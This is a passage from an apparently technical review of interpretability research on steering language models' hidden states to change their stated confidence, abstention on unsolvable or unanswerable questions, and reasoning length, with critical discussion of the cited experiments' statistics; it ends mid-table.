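The experiment also can't fully separate the model's knowledge that a problem has no answer from its tendency to say so. The knowledge and verbalization directions have a cosine similarity of 0.47, so a push along the knowledge direction moves the verbalization probe's reading 47% as much as an equal push along the verbalization direction. Steering along the knowledge direction may therefore have increased abstention partly by changing what the model was about to say. If the combined direction is the sum of the two, rescaled to length 1, a push along it moves each probe's reading √((1 + 0.47)/2), or 86%, as much as an equal push along that probe's own direction.

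### Limiting the damage with a gate

Xiros and colleagues added a gate to keep steering from making the models abstain on solvable problems. At each token, the gate adds the steering vector only if the knowledge probe outputs a probability above 0.5. With the gate, abstention stayed low on solvable problems and still rose on unsolvable ones. The combined direction worked best in Qwen3 4B, and the knowledge direction alone worked best in Qwen3 30B.

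The gate leaves the hidden state unchanged wherever the probe classifies the problem as solvable, so steering seldom pushes the model to reverse a sound judgement. Elsewhere, steering strengthens a signal that already indicates a defect in the problem. Gated steering therefore tests whether a model that has detected a defect can be made to abstain.

Anyone repeating the experiment should check which way the gate works. Xiros and colleagues write that it confines steering to tokens where the model shows "latent solving capacity". Taken literally, this means the gate would allow steering on solvable problems, where it does harm. In their two worked examples, however, a positive knowledge score means "unsolvable". If these scores are logits, the licence-plate problem's score of +0.72 corresponds to a probability of 0.67 that the problem is unsolvable, and the gate would open. The reported results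 fit a gate that opens on unsolvable problems, not the literal description.

The threshold is also worth checking, because about 81% of the knowledge probe's training data came from unsolvable problems. Unless the researchers corrected for this, the probe would output about 0.81 for a hidden state that carried no information about whether the problem was solvable, and the gate would be open by default.

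In *Dr. No*, Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) used a gradual gate and also measured accuracy. They steered with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few directions, called features, chosen from thousands. In Qwen3.5 2B, they picked three features that were more active when the model correctly abstained and three that were more active when it answered correctly. They strengthened the abstention features and weakened the answering features at the prompt tokens, before the model began to write.

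Their gate multiplies the push by

g = σ((u − τ)/T)

where u is the average activity of the abstention features at the last prompt token. They set τ halfway between the typical values of u for abstentions and for answers, and T to a quarter of the distance between those values. An input with the typical value for abstentions therefore gets σ(2), or 88%, of the full push, and an input with the typical value for answers gets 12%.

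Averaged over three sets of mathematics problems, steering raised correct abstention from 71.0% to 88.2% and lowered accuracy on answerable problems from 71.3% to 69.2%. This is a much better trade-off than Xiros and colleagues got with ungated steering, although the models and tests differ. But Hasanov and colleagues got almost the same result without changing the hidden states, by discarding answers to which the model had assigned low token probabilities. Correct abstention was then 84.9% and accuracy on answerable problems was 68.9%. Steering improved the decision to answer only slightly more than this filter did, and neither method raised accuracy on answerable problems.

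### No effect in Gemma and Llama

In Gemma 4 31B and Llama 3.1 8B, the same procedure changed the probes' readings but caused no statistically detectable change in the abstention rate, with or without the gate. Xiros and colleagues report this in an appendix, although it covers two of the four models they steered. The main result, selective control over abstention, therefore holds only for two sizes of one model family.

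The sample was large enough to rule out an effect like the one in Qwen3 4B. With 280 problems and an abstention rate of 30%, for instance, the difference between two separate runs has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so the comparison could miss a change of 5 points but not one of 60.

The probes' readings are weaker evidence. If they came from the layer that the researchers had just steered, they had to change, as in the experiment of Sanyal and colleagues. The prompting results are more informative. When the researchers told Gemma in the prompt that the problem was very likely unsolvable, only the verbalization probe's verdict changed on 55.2% of unsolvable problems, only the knowledge probe's changed on 8.4%, and the model abstained more often. Changing the prompt thus raised both the verbalization reading and the rate of abstention, but raising the reading directly through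 steering did not change how often the model abstained. In Gemma, the verbalization direction seems to reflect the decision to abstain without controlling it.

Other work suggests that steering had no effect on Llama because of the direction or the task. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, steered the same Llama model at a nearby layer on factual questions. Their difference-of-means direction raised abstention by 44 percentage points on questions where the model's wrong answers varied from one attempt to the next. A direction tuned for detection raised it by 32 points, with the same side effect on unrelated text. This second direction was better for detection and less effective for steering, but it still raised abstention, so the use of probe weights can't be the whole reason that Xiros and colleagues saw no change. Declaring a mathematics problem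 defective partway through a solution may also depend on different parts of the computation from replying "I don't know" to a factual question.

Steering left Llama's abstention rate unchanged, but Xiros and colleagues don't report how many of its solutions were correct, so their result doesn't show whether accuracy changed. Steering could have made the solutions worse without causing Llama to abstain, and the judge would still have counted them as attempts.

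### Choosing a direction by its effect

Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, chose their direction by what it did to abstention. They gave Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B a passage and a question, and asked them to reply "unanswerable" if the passage didn't contain the answer. They computed a difference of means between unanswerable and answerable examples at every layer and at several tokens just before the reply. They then added each of these vectors in turn and measured its effect on "un", the first token of "unanswerable":

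score = average of ln(p/(1 − p))

where p is the probability of "un" as the next token. The vector with the highest score became the steering direction. The researchers added it at one layer and one token position, in either direction.

| Strength | Abstention on unanswerable questions | Abstention on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 19.4% | 2.0% |
| +2 | 96.8% | 95.2% |

These figures are averages over four sets of questions and both models. Some success was expected because the researchers had picked the direction for its effect on "un", but the range is too wide for that choice alone to explain. An early Llama model and an early Gemma 3 model both responded strongly, so the null results of Xiros and colleagues don't mean that these families are generally resistant to such steering.

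The strong positive push made the models abstain on nearly every question, which made them useless for judging answerability. Their accuracy on answerable questions could not exceed 4.8%. If abstaining on an unanswerable question counts as correct, they would get at most 50.8% on an even mix of answerable and unanswerable questions, compared with 50% for a model that always abstained. On ReliableMath, where most problems are unsolvable, always abstaining would get 78%, so a single combined score could make severe over-abstention look like an improvement.

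The direction detects unanswerable questions fairly well. When used to classify questions from the set it came from, it did almost as well as a trained classifier. But a fixed push raises every question's score by the same amount, so it brings both answerable and unanswerable questions closer to the level at which the model abstains, without helping the model tell them apart. A gate avoids this by making the push depend on the question.

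It is unclear how large a vector Lavi and colleagues added. Under their formula, a strength of 2 adds a vector of length 2. That should barely change the hidden state in the middle layers of Gemma 3 12B, where the variances that Sadeghi and Becker report imply a typical spread of 60 to 85 units in each of thousands of dimensions. Lavi and colleagues may instead have multiplied the original difference of means by the strength, which would give a much longer vector.

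### Acting on the signal through text

The answerability signal can also be useful without steering. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to detect unanswerable mathematics problems while a reasoning model worked on them. The probe's accuracy passed 80% by the end of the reasoning in most of their five models. When its output crossed a threshold, they inserted a warning that the problem might lack information, told the model to reply "I don't know" if it did, and let the model end its reasoning early.

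Steering raised DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B's abstention rate on 284 unanswerable problems from 16.9% to 60.9%, while its accuracy on 284 answerable problems went from 62.0% to 60.9%. Across the five models, abstention rose by 24 to 53 percentage points, and accuracy on answerable problems changed by −2.5 to +0.7 points. Small losses in accuracy would be hard to detect because each accuracy figure has a standard error of nearly 3 points.

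Ending the reasoning early wasn't enough on its own. When Liu and colleagues removed the warning and kept the early exit, the same model's abstention rate reached only 26.1%, and the share of unanswerable problems with an invented answer rose from 27.8% to 33.4%.

Liu and colleagues changed the text, which affected the hidden states only indirectly. Their result shows that the probe can identify useful moments to intervene. It doesn't show that the signal the probe detects causes abstention, since the warning could work through any part of the model.

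### Why the solvability result can still stand

These experiments don't overturn Sanyal and colleagues' finding that accuracy didn't change when a solvability probe's output flipped. The two sets of results are consistent for Llama 3.1 8B, which Sanyal and colleagues list in their appendix and Xiros and colleagues also steered. In both experiments, the probe readings changed but the measured behaviour didn't.

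Steering a different signal, the judgement that a problem has no answer, did change abstention. A prediction that the model will fail doesn't make abstaining correct, because the problem still has an answer and a failed attempt lowers accuracy no more than abstaining does. When Sanyal and colleagues steered their models towards "unsolved", accuracy barely changed on problems the models could solve, so the models can't have given up on many of them. Steering towards "unsolvable" made Qwen3 4B give up on many problems it could solve.

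Lavi and colleagues also show that changing a single token position can control a response. This weakens one explanation for the null result on solvability, that steering at one token is always too weak to have an effect. But their outcome depended largely on the next word, while a solution to a hard problem takes hundreds of words, and no single token determines whether it is correct. The steering strengths can't be compared either, because Xiros and colleagues steered at every token, and the strength of the single intervention by Sanyal and colleagues is unknown.

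Researchers could compare the two signals directly by steering both in one model, at the same layer and tokens and with vectors of equal length, and counting right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately. If steering the answerability signal turned right answers into abstentions while steering the solvability signal left all three counts unchanged, the difference would come from the signals themselves. If neither had any effect until the researchers steered every token, the difference would more likely come from which tokens were steered.

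## Steering confidence in short answers: reports and abstention

Researchers have also steered confidence in models that reply with only a number, a phrase or the label of an option. In these experiments, steering can change accuracy only if the model chooses its answer after steering is applied. When the prompt already contains the answer, or the researchers never ask for one, steering can change only the confidence the model reports.

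Miao and Ungar mainly steered confidence ratings that models gave without solving the problem. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) steered ratings of answers that the model had already given. The same group at Google DeepMind ran the abstention experiment on Gemma 3 27B, steering the model just before it chose an option or abstained.

| Experiment | What the model writes under steering | Could accuracy change? |
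|---|---|---|
| Miao and Ungar, rating only | A rating from 0 to 100 | No, it gives no answer |
| Miao and Ungar, rating and solution | A rating, then a solution | Yes |
| Kumaran and colleagues, verbal confidence | A rating of an answer in the prompt | No, the answer is fixed |
| Kumaran and colleagues, abstention | An option from 1 to 4, or 5 to abstain | Yes |

### Ratings without answers

In their main steering test, Miao and Ungar asked models to rate from 0 to 100 how confident they were that they could solve a problem, and told them not to solve it. They added the confidence vector at every token of the reply. These are the average ratings on MATH, a set of competition problems:

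| Model | α = −0.75 | −0.50 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 23.1 | 51.4 | 57.2 | 64.7 | 64.7 | 88.6 | 99.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.2 | 29.3 | 37.4 | 45.3 | 55.1 | 71.4 | 85.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.3 | 35.7 | 48.6 | 66.0 | 82.1 | 84.3 | 92.5 |

Miao and Ungar call the relationship approximately linear. This fits Llama fairly well, but Mistral's rating didn't change between α = 0 and 0.25 and then jumped by 24 points. The range also varies by question set. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the same steering strengths moved Qwen's rating only from 52.6 to 64.1.

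A vector built only from MATH problems also worked on MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, where it moved Llama's average rating from 3.6 to 76.2. However, Llama's unsteered rating on MMLU was 18.7 in this test and 48.5 in the main one. The choice of vector can't explain that gap, because no vector is applied at α = 0. Something else must have changed, perhaps the prompt or the sample of questions, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than the exact ratings.

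It is less clear that the vector represents confidence. The 11 framings used to derive it were mostly notes in the prompt that asked for different ratings, such as "Assign confidence below 20 for most problems". For each question, Miao and Ungar compared the hidden states just before high ratings with those just before low ratings. The framing differs between these two groups, although they say the comparison controls for it. The vector may therefore partly encode an instruction to write a low or high number, which needn't involve any change in the model's estimate of its chance of success. A test with a different kind of response would help. For example, the researchers could make wrong answers lose points and check whether steering with the same vector makes the model attempt more problems.

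Miao and Ungar used the vector to improve calibration. For each question, a probe estimated how often the model would solve it. They then applied the steering strength that had produced that level of stated confidence, on average, on a separate set of questions. The strength was negative when the model's rating was overconfident and positive when it was underconfident.

They measured the result with expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar stated confidence, weighted by group size. On MATH, the error fell from 14.9 to 3.7 points in Llama, from 35.1 to 3.3 in Mistral and from 36.0 to 10.7 in Qwen. Steering could not improve accuracy, because the models solved the problems in a separate pass without it.

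The probe already estimates the model's chance of success, and a program could show that number to the user without steering anything. Miao and Ungar don't report the calibration error of the probe's own estimates, so it isn't clear whether passing them through the model improves or worsens their calibration.

### How separate stated confidence is from correctness

The probes for stated confidence and for correctness have almost perpendicular weights, as the first section described, but the two properties could still share information along other directions. To test this, Miao and Ungar found ten directions in Qwen2.5-7B that predicted stated confidence and ten that predicted correctness. After they removed the correctness directions from the hidden states, a probe for stated confidence kept 96 to 99% of its original explained variance. After they removed the confidence directions instead,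 the correctness probe kept 72 to 96%. Most of the information that predicts stated confidence is therefore separate from the information that predicts correctness.

Perpendicular weights don't mean that the two readings are unrelated across questions. Suppose that one probe reads the first number of a hidden state and another reads the second. Their weights, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are perpendicular, but if easy questions tend to raise both numbers, the readings will rise and fall together. In general, the covariance of the two readings is

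w₁ᵀ Σ w₂

where Σ is the matrix of covariances between the numbers in the hidden state. This covariance can be large even though a push along w₁ leaves the second reading unchanged. A model's stated confidence can thus be a useful guide to its accuracy even if pushing on the first does nothing to the second. In Qwen, the strongest correlation that Miao and Ungar found between combinations of the confidence and correctness directions was 0.40.

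Miao and Ungar, however, steered with a difference of means rather than the confidence probe's weights. When they computed both directions as differences of means, the cosine similarity between confidence and correctness reached +0.26 with the rating-only prompt but fell to −0.63 with a prompt that asked for a rating and a solution together. With the second prompt, the hidden states associated with high ratings lie in the direction of those for problems the model tends to get wrong.

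They call this "reasoning contamination" and suggest that the model mistakes the effort of solving a hard problem for engagement, which inflates its confidence. But their combined prompt tells the model to give the rating before the solution. They also took the hidden states for their analysis at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, so the solution can't have affected those states, although the instruction to produce one could have.

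With the combined prompt, steering also lowered accuracy, though Miao and Ungar don't report by how much. The −0.63 similarity may explain this, since a push towards higher ratings could also move the hidden state towards those of failed problems. A simpler explanation is the size of the push. At α = 0.75, the added vector is three-quarters as long as a typical hidden state, and the model would receive it at every token of the solution. In the abstention experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, the largest push was 6% of the typical length, applied at a single token. Without a random-direction control, we can't tell whether Miao and Ungar's push lowered accuracy because of its direction or its size.

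Other evidence suggests some overlap between confidence and correctness. According to Kumaran and colleagues' verbal-confidence paper, Teplica and colleagues (2025) found in *SCIURus* that some of the same model components contribute to both accuracy and a probe's estimate of whether the model knows the answer. That estimate is closer to Miao and Ungar's correctness signal than to the rating a model states. An internal estimate of success could share components with problem solving while the stated rating depends mostly on something else.

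### Ratings of a finished answer

In the verbal-confidence study, Kumaran and colleagues wanted to know when a model forms the confidence it reports. They had Gemma 3 27B answer general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA, and it got 77.4% right. They then showed it each question with the answer it had given and asked it to rate its confidence by choosing one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

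The model might assess the answer only when it reaches the request for a rating, or it might assess the answer right after reading it, store the result in a hidden state and retrieve it later. A token can only use information from earlier tokens, so the hidden state at the line break just after the answer can't contain information about the request, which comes later. If steering at that line break changes the rating, this suggests that the model has already stored something there.

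Steering at the line break changed the rating, most strongly in layers 21 to 25 of the model's 62. Steering at the last token before the rating also changed it, most strongly in layers 30 to 35. Steering had no effect at the token immediately after the line break or at an earlier colon in the instructions. These null results serve as controls, showing that the effect of a push of this size depends on which token it is applied to.

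In a second experiment, Kumaran and colleagues copied the line break's hidden state from one question to another instead of using a steering vector. Copying it from a question with a low confidence rating to one with a high rating lowered the second question's rating, and the reverse raised it. Copying between questions with similar ratings had much less effect. The copied state came from an unrelated question, so it can't have carried useful facts about the new answer. The change in rating must have come from something more general, such as a stored level of confidence.

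They also blocked the model from passing information between chosen tokens. For this they used a shorter prompt, which asked for a rating from 0 to 9, to leave fewer other routes for the information. Blocking information from the line break to the final token changed the rating in about 21% of cases, compared with about 10% in a control. Blocking information passed directly from the question and answer to the final token had no more effect than the control. The model therefore seems to make its judgement earlier and retrieve it at the final token.

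Kumaran and colleagues go slightly too far when they say that the model forms this confidence automatically while it answers, and that giving it the finished answer produces exactly the same hidden state at the line break as generating the answer would. The hidden states match only if the preceding text is also the same. The rating prompt begins with a statement that the model will see an answer it gave previously, which could hint that an evaluation is coming. The experiment shows that the model assesses the answer before it reads the explicit request for a rating, but it may not do so in every ordinary reply.

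The stored signal contains information beyond token probabilities. Six measures of the answer's token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in ratings, and the hidden state at the line break explained a further 38%. But the rating was slightly worse than the average log-probability of the answer's tokens at telling right answers from wrong ones (AUC 0.71 versus 0.75).

Accuracy could not change in any of these tests, since the answer was already in the prompt. But the results show when the confidence signal becomes available, which matters for whether it could affect accuracy. In a short answer, the confidence stored at the line break comes too late to affect the answer before it. It could affect a later correction, and Kumaran and colleagues cite their own follow-up work linking this signal to error detection. In a long chain of thought, a model may still have the chance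 to revise a candidate answer after reaching it.

### Steering the decision to answer

In the abstention experiment, the model chose its answer after it was steered. Kumaran and colleagues used multiple-choice versions of questions from SimpleQA, a difficult factual dataset, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. The model had to reply with a single digit and no reasoning, so the experiment tests recall of facts and can't show whether confidence improves a chain of reasoning.

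The instructions stated that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one, and that the model should choose 5 if none was clearly correct. Choosing 5 could therefore mean "I am not sure" or "none of these is right". The second meaning is closer to the answerability judgement that Xiros and colleagues steered.

The steering vector mixes these meanings too. Kumaran and colleagues ranked questions by the margin

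m = C_best − C_abstain

where C_best is the probability of the most likely real option and C_abstain is the probability of 5. They then took the difference of means between high-margin and low-margin questions. The two groups did differ in confidence, with an average C_best of 0.64 in one and 0.29 in the other. But the average C_abstain also differed, at 0.12 and 0.27. A push along this vector may directly make the digit 5 less likely, whatever it does to the model's assessment of the options.

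The same overlap weakens their explanation of how steering works. They used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable, and concluded that 67.1% of the effect on abstention came from a shift in confidence towards the real options. They measured this shift as the change in m. But Gemma always chose the most likely digit, so it abstained whenever m was below zero, which makes the intermediate variable nearly the same thing as the decision it is meant to explain.

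Some of the change in C_best also follows from arithmetic, because the five probabilities must add up to 1. Without steering, C_best averaged 0.37 and C_abstain averaged 0.25. If the other three options had probabilities of 0.15, 0.13 and 0.10, and steering doubled the weight of option 5 (abstaining) but left the other four weights alone, the total weight would rise from 1 to 1.25. C_abstain would become 0.50/1.25 = 0.40 and C_best would become 0.37/1.25 = 0.30. The model would now abstain, and its measured confidence in the best option would have fallen by 0.07, even though the relative weights of the four answers had not changed.

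An earlier phase of the same study, in which the models had to pick one of the four options, provides better evidence that confidence affects abstention. Confidence in that phase could not reflect a tendency to choose 5, because 5 was not available. It still predicted which questions Gemma would later abstain on. After the researchers accounted for question difficulty, each increase of 0.1 in confidence was associated with about 43% lower odds of abstaining. This correlation can't establish the cause, but it separates confidence from the tendency to choose 5 better than the steering test does.

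Token probability and stated confidence don't fully explain abstention, however. A probe on the hidden state just before the answer could predict the part they left unexplained, with an AUC of 0.77. Kumaran and colleagues don't know what additional information the probe picks up. The steering vector comes from the same token, so it could carry some of that information.

The two studies from this group also found different effects from steering just before the answer. In the abstention experiment, it changed whether Gemma answered. In the verbal-confidence study, steering at the equivalent token had no effect on the later rating. The tasks and vectors differ, so the results don't contradict each other, but they suggest that a model can become more willing to answer without rating its answer more highly. Researchers could test this by steering at that token, letting the model choose an answer,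 and then asking for a rating without further steering.

### Counting right, wrong and missing answers

The table adds the unsteered results to the figures in the first section and splits all the questions into right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. The steered results come from 500 questions and are averages over steering at layers 30 to 40, while the unsteered results come from the full set of 1,000.

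| | Strongest push towards low confidence | No steering | Strongest push towards high confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 19.8% | 41.6% | 49.9% |
| Wrong | 13.7% | 31.2% | 43.1% |
| Abstained | 66.5% | 27.2% | 7.0% |
| Accuracy on answered questions | 59.2% | 57.1% | 53.7% |

The share of all questions that Gemma got right under steering is its coverage multiplied by its accuracy on the questions it answered. This is 0.335 × 0.592 = 0.198 for the low push and 0.93 × 0.537 = 0.499 for the high push. From the low push to the high push, the share rose by 30.1 points and coverage rose by 59.5 points. If Gemma answered every question under the high push that it had answered under the low push, with the same results, then it got 30.1/59.5, or about 51%, of the additional questions right.

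A model with fixed knowledge can produce this pattern. Imagine 100 questions on which the model's preferred option never changes. When steered towards low confidence, it answers 34 of them and gets 20 right, which is 59%. Steering towards high confidence makes it answer another 59, of which it gets 30 right. Its accuracy on answered questions falls to 54% (50 of 93), while the number of correct answers rises from 20 to 50.

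Without steering or an option to abstain, Gemma got 55.1% of the four-option questions right. When it could still abstain, the strongest push towards high confidence gave 49.9%, so steering recovered most of the correct answers lost to abstention but didn't raise its score above 55.1%. The gap of about 5 points is largely due to the 7% of questions on which it still abstained. If it had answered those too, and got 45% of them right, it would have scored about 53%. With 500 questions, the standard error of such a score is about 2.2 points, so 53% is consistent with 55.1%, but also with a small gain or loss in ability that the experiment was too small to detect.

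The option to abstain can change a score this much without steering or any other change to the model. DeepSeek 671B, a much larger open model, got 67.7% of questions right when it had to answer. When it could abstain, it did so on 82.0% of the questions and got only 13.8% of all questions right, but its accuracy on the questions it answered rose to 76.7%.

Lowering Gemma's confidence raised its accuracy on answered questions less than we might expect. If steering only made the model more selective, it should have kept the answers it was most sure of. Gemma's confidence in the forced-choice phase had an AUC of 0.63 for telling right answers from wrong ones. Assuming confidence is normally distributed with the same spread for right and wrong answers, the most confident third should be about 67% correct. The observed accuracy was 59.2%, about two standard errors lower. (Kumaran and colleagues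 also give an AUC of 0.81 when they describe how they calibrated Gemma, which would imply about 85%.) Steering towards low confidence may have suppressed answers with little regard to whether they were right. Or the model's confidence may have changed when the researchers added the new instructions and the fifth option.

Whether more answers are better depends on the cost of mistakes. Suppose that a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns nothing and a wrong answer costs c points. For every 100 questions, the scores would be:

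- with the strongest push towards low confidence, 19.8 − 13.7c;
- with the strongest push towards high confidence, 49.9 − 43.1c.

The two scores are equal when c, the penalty for a wrong answer, is about 1.02 points. With a penalty of a third of a point, steering towards high confidence scores 35.6 and steering towards low confidence scores 15.3. With a penalty of 3 points, steering towards high confidence scores −79 and steering towards low confidence scores −21. The same change in behaviour can therefore look like a large improvement or a large loss, depending on the scoring rule.

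For a single question that the model has a probability p of getting right, answering is worthwhile when p − c(1 − p) is above zero, or

p > c/(1 + c)

If a wrong answer loses 3 points, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. Researchers can tell a model to use such a threshold, as Kumaran and colleagues did in the last phase of the study. For GPT-4o, raising the threshold by 10 percentage points increased accuracy on answered questions by about 1.1 percentage points, but the model also abstained more often. The original wording had little effect on Gemma, which abstained on fewer than 5% of questions at thresholds below 80%, but a paraphrase of the same instruction worked. Prompting can therefore trade coverage for accuracy, as steering can, though the exact wording can matter a great deal.

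### Whether steering changes the preferred option

Kumaran and colleagues don't report whether steering changed which of the four options Gemma ranked highest, which we would need to know to tell whether it affected ability. They did compare the forced-choice phase with the phase that offered abstention, both without steering. Gemma's original choice remained the highest-ranked of the four options on 77.5% of the questions it later answered and 66.9% of those on which it abstained.

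So the model's preferred option changed on about a quarter of the questions when the researchers altered the instructions and added the option to abstain. The 100-question example is therefore simplified, because it assumes fixed preferences. Steering could also have changed many preferences while leaving overall accuracy about the same, if changes from wrong to right roughly balanced those from right to wrong.

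The researchers already recorded the probabilities needed to check this. For each question and steering strength, they could ignore the probability of 5 and take the most likely of the other four options, even where the model abstained. This would give a score over all 500 questions at every strength. If that score stayed level while abstention fell, steering would have changed the decision to answer without changing the model's ability to pick the right option. If steering towards high confidence raised the score and a random vector of the same length didn't, that would be evidence that confidence helps the model recall facts.

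## Steering confidence during long chains of thought

In their abstention experiment, Kumaran and colleagues had the model write a single digit. They left open whether steering would also work when a model's uncertainty is spread over a long chain of reasoning. Cheng and colleagues studied that case in three reasoning models. The Olmo results in the first section showed that moderate steering changed how long the model reasoned but barely changed its accuracy.

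### Finding the direction at answer proposals

The three models were Olmo 3 32B Think, Qwen 3 32B and DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B ("Distill" below), a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained to imitate its larger R1. Each model answered up to 200 questions from each of five benchmarks, four times per question. AIME 2026 has 30 problems from a US high-school mathematics competition, GSM8K has grade-school word problems, and OMEGA-500 has harder mathematics. The other two are multiple-choice: GPQA Diamond covers graduate-level science, and MMLU-Pro covers general knowledge.

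Cheng and colleagues call a sentence an answer proposal if it gives a candidate answer and the model could plausibly stop soon after it, as in "Therefore, I think the answer is X." A hedged guess doesn't count. Another language model marked the proposals. The researchers also marked 60 traces themselves, and about 89% of the model's selections there matched theirs.

For each benchmark, the researchers made a confidence vector from 100 proposals with high confidence ratings on the scale from 0 to 9 and 100 with low ratings. The five vectors for each model had cosine similarities of at least 0.85. The proposals ranked in nearly the same order when the ratings were numbers from 1 to 100, or "low", "medium" or "high", so the vector doesn't just encode a particular digit.

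Confidence tends to rise during a trace, so the vector could instead encode how far along the trace is. To check this, the researchers built a second vector from high- and low-confidence proposals at similar positions in their traces. Matching removed 83% of the difference in position between the two groups, and the second vector kept 89% of the original's effect on backtracking.

### The effect on backtracking

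The next word after a proposal in the middle of a trace was "Wait", "But" or a similar backtracking word 52 to 62% of the time, depending on the model, compared with less than 2% after the last proposal. The researchers therefore used the probability of a backtracking word as a second measure of steering. For comparison, they made a "commitment vector", the difference between the means for final and earlier proposals.

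The table shows how far each measure moved between α = −1 and α = 1, with the push at a single token.

| Model | Stated confidence, confidence vector | Stated confidence, commitment vector | Backtracking probability, confidence vector | Backtracking probability, commitment vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo | 4.7 points | 1.1 points | 58.5% | 55.6% |
| Qwen | 4.3 points | 1.2 points | 64.5% | 64.1% |
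| Distill | 6.1 points | 0.6 points | 74.4% | 81.4% |

The researchers fitted the confidence vector only to confidence ratings, but it controlled backtracking about as well as the commitment vector, which was made for that purpose. The commitment vector barely changed the confidence ratings. The two vectors are nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of 0.03 in the layers where the confidence vector works best.

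Steering here changed a behaviour that was not used to make the vector. This is better evidence of a changed internal state than Sanyal and colleagues had, because their only measure of that state was the probe that supplied their steering direction. But the figures are for the best of each model's five vectors. Olmo's GPQA vector changed the backtracking probability by only 24 percentage points.

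When steering makes the model less likely to write "Wait", the model often keeps reasoning without the word, so the drop in probability also overstates how often it stops. The researchers steered the last token of proposals after which the model had backtracked, using α = 1. The probability of a backtracking word fell by 48 to 71 points, but the share of continuations that ended the reasoning within 128 tokens rose by only 11 to 26 points.

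Adding text could raise that share as much as changing the hidden states did. When the researchers left the hidden states alone and appended a confident sentence such as "Therefore, my final answer is X", the share rose by 16 to 44 points. A neutral "So the answer is X" raised it by 6 to 24 points. A model may therefore stop partly because it has just repeated its answer, regardless of its confidence.

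It is also unclear how much confidence determines when an unsteered model stops. The rank correlation between stated confidence at a proposal and stopping there was 0.15 across all traces, where the maximum possible was 0.59, and 0.01 in traces with wrong answers. The hidden state's position along the confidence vector predicted stopping much better in Olmo (0.49) and Qwen (0.64), but not at all in Distill (0.00), where steering worked just as well. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that a model may respond to a strong push along a direction it otherwise uses little. They also found traces in which the model gave up and settled on an answer because it had already spent so long on the problem.

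### Steering from a proposal onwards

In the next experiment, the models continued from a proposal while the researchers steered every new token. When the proposal came from the middle of a trace, steering towards confidence shortened the rest of the reasoning by 1,323 tokens and led to 4.18 fewer later proposals, averaged over the three models. Steering towards doubt added 2,511 tokens and 4.75 proposals.

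One AIME problem asks for the smallest set of integers that has exactly 4,040 "cousins", a relation that the problem defines. Without steering, Olmo proposed the correct answer, 107, and then wrote that the answer might be smaller. With α = 0.5, it stopped after proposing 107.

These averages use a different strength for each model and sign. Cheng and colleagues chose those strengths using results on the test set itself, while requiring the change in accuracy to stay close to zero. This selection partly explains why they found a minimal loss of accuracy. The table lists all the strengths for the confidence vector, with an asterisk on the chosen ones. Changes in length are in tokens and cover proposals in the middle of a trace, while changes in accuracy are in percentage points and cover all proposals.

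| α | Olmo length | Olmo accuracy | Qwen length | Qwen accuracy | Distill length | Distill accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | +11,672 | −5.2 | +19,624 | −41.2 | not reported | not reported |
| −0.25 | +3,472 | +0.2* | +2,183 | −0.7* | +7,740 | −7.0 |
| −0.1 | +1,018 | +0.4 | +602 | 0.0 | +1,877 | −1.2* |
| 0.1 | −647 | −0.2 | −284 | −0.1 | −751 | +0.1 |
| 0.25 | −1,282 | +0.1 | −618 | −0.6* | −1,239 | +0.4 |
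| 0.5 | −1,742 | 0.0 | −473 | −3.2 | −1,446 | 0.0* |
| 0.75 | −1,906 | −0.6* | +2,170 | −13.6 | −694 | −1.8 |

The selection matters little for Olmo, whose accuracy stayed within 0.6 points of its baseline at every strength from −0.25 to 0.75, but it matters more for Qwen. At α = 0.5, Qwen lost 3.2 points of accuracy and saved fewer tokens than at 0.25, and at 0.75 its traces became longer. Stronger steering towards "confidence" no longer made the model commit sooner, so the losses at these strengths probably reflect general disruption. In all three models, the strongest steering towards doubt multiplied the number of tokens and lowered accuracy. No strength raised accuracy by more than 0.4 points.

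Even the small measured changes are compatible with a real loss of accuracy. Olmo at α = 0.75 lost about 10 right answers and gained 7 per 500 continuations. The formula for paired differences gives a standard error between 0.4 and 0.8 points, depending on how similar the four continuations from each proposal are, so a true loss of 1.5 to 2.3 points would be compatible with the result.

The accuracy figures also combine two kinds of starting point, final proposals and proposals in the middle of a trace. About half were final proposals, where the model was about to stop anyway and steering had little to change. If steering changed no answers there, the loss from proposals in the middle of a trace would be about twice the combined figure, or 1.2 points for Olmo at α = 0.75.

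Cheng and colleagues ran no random-direction control, but the commitment vector gives a partial comparison. In Olmo, it lowered accuracy by 16.0 points at α = 0.5 and 68.2 points at 0.75, while the confidence vector lowered it by at most 0.6. Since α sets the added vector's size relative to the length of the hidden state, the drop in accuracy must depend on more than that size. The difference may not come from direction alone, though, because the researchers added the two vectors at different layers.

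### Why early stopping costs so little

Stopping at a proposal changes a model's accuracy by

P(right now, wrong after continuing) − P(wrong now, right after continuing)

Between 84 and 89% of traces contained only one distinct answer. These traces add nothing to either term, because continuing them would only have repeated that answer. In the other traces, stopping early can help or hurt.

These percentages may be slightly too high. Cheng and colleagues left out traces that reached the 32,768-token limit without an answer, and those may be the ones that switch between candidate answers. The judge model also missed about a fifth of the proposals in the hand-marked mathematics traces, some of which could have contained a different answer.

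The first section gave Olmo's results on questions that it answered correctly only some of the time. Adding up all three models, at the chosen strengths, gives these counts:

| Steering | Wrong proposals corrected (of 744 continuations) | Right proposals lost (of 652 continuations) |
|---|---|---|
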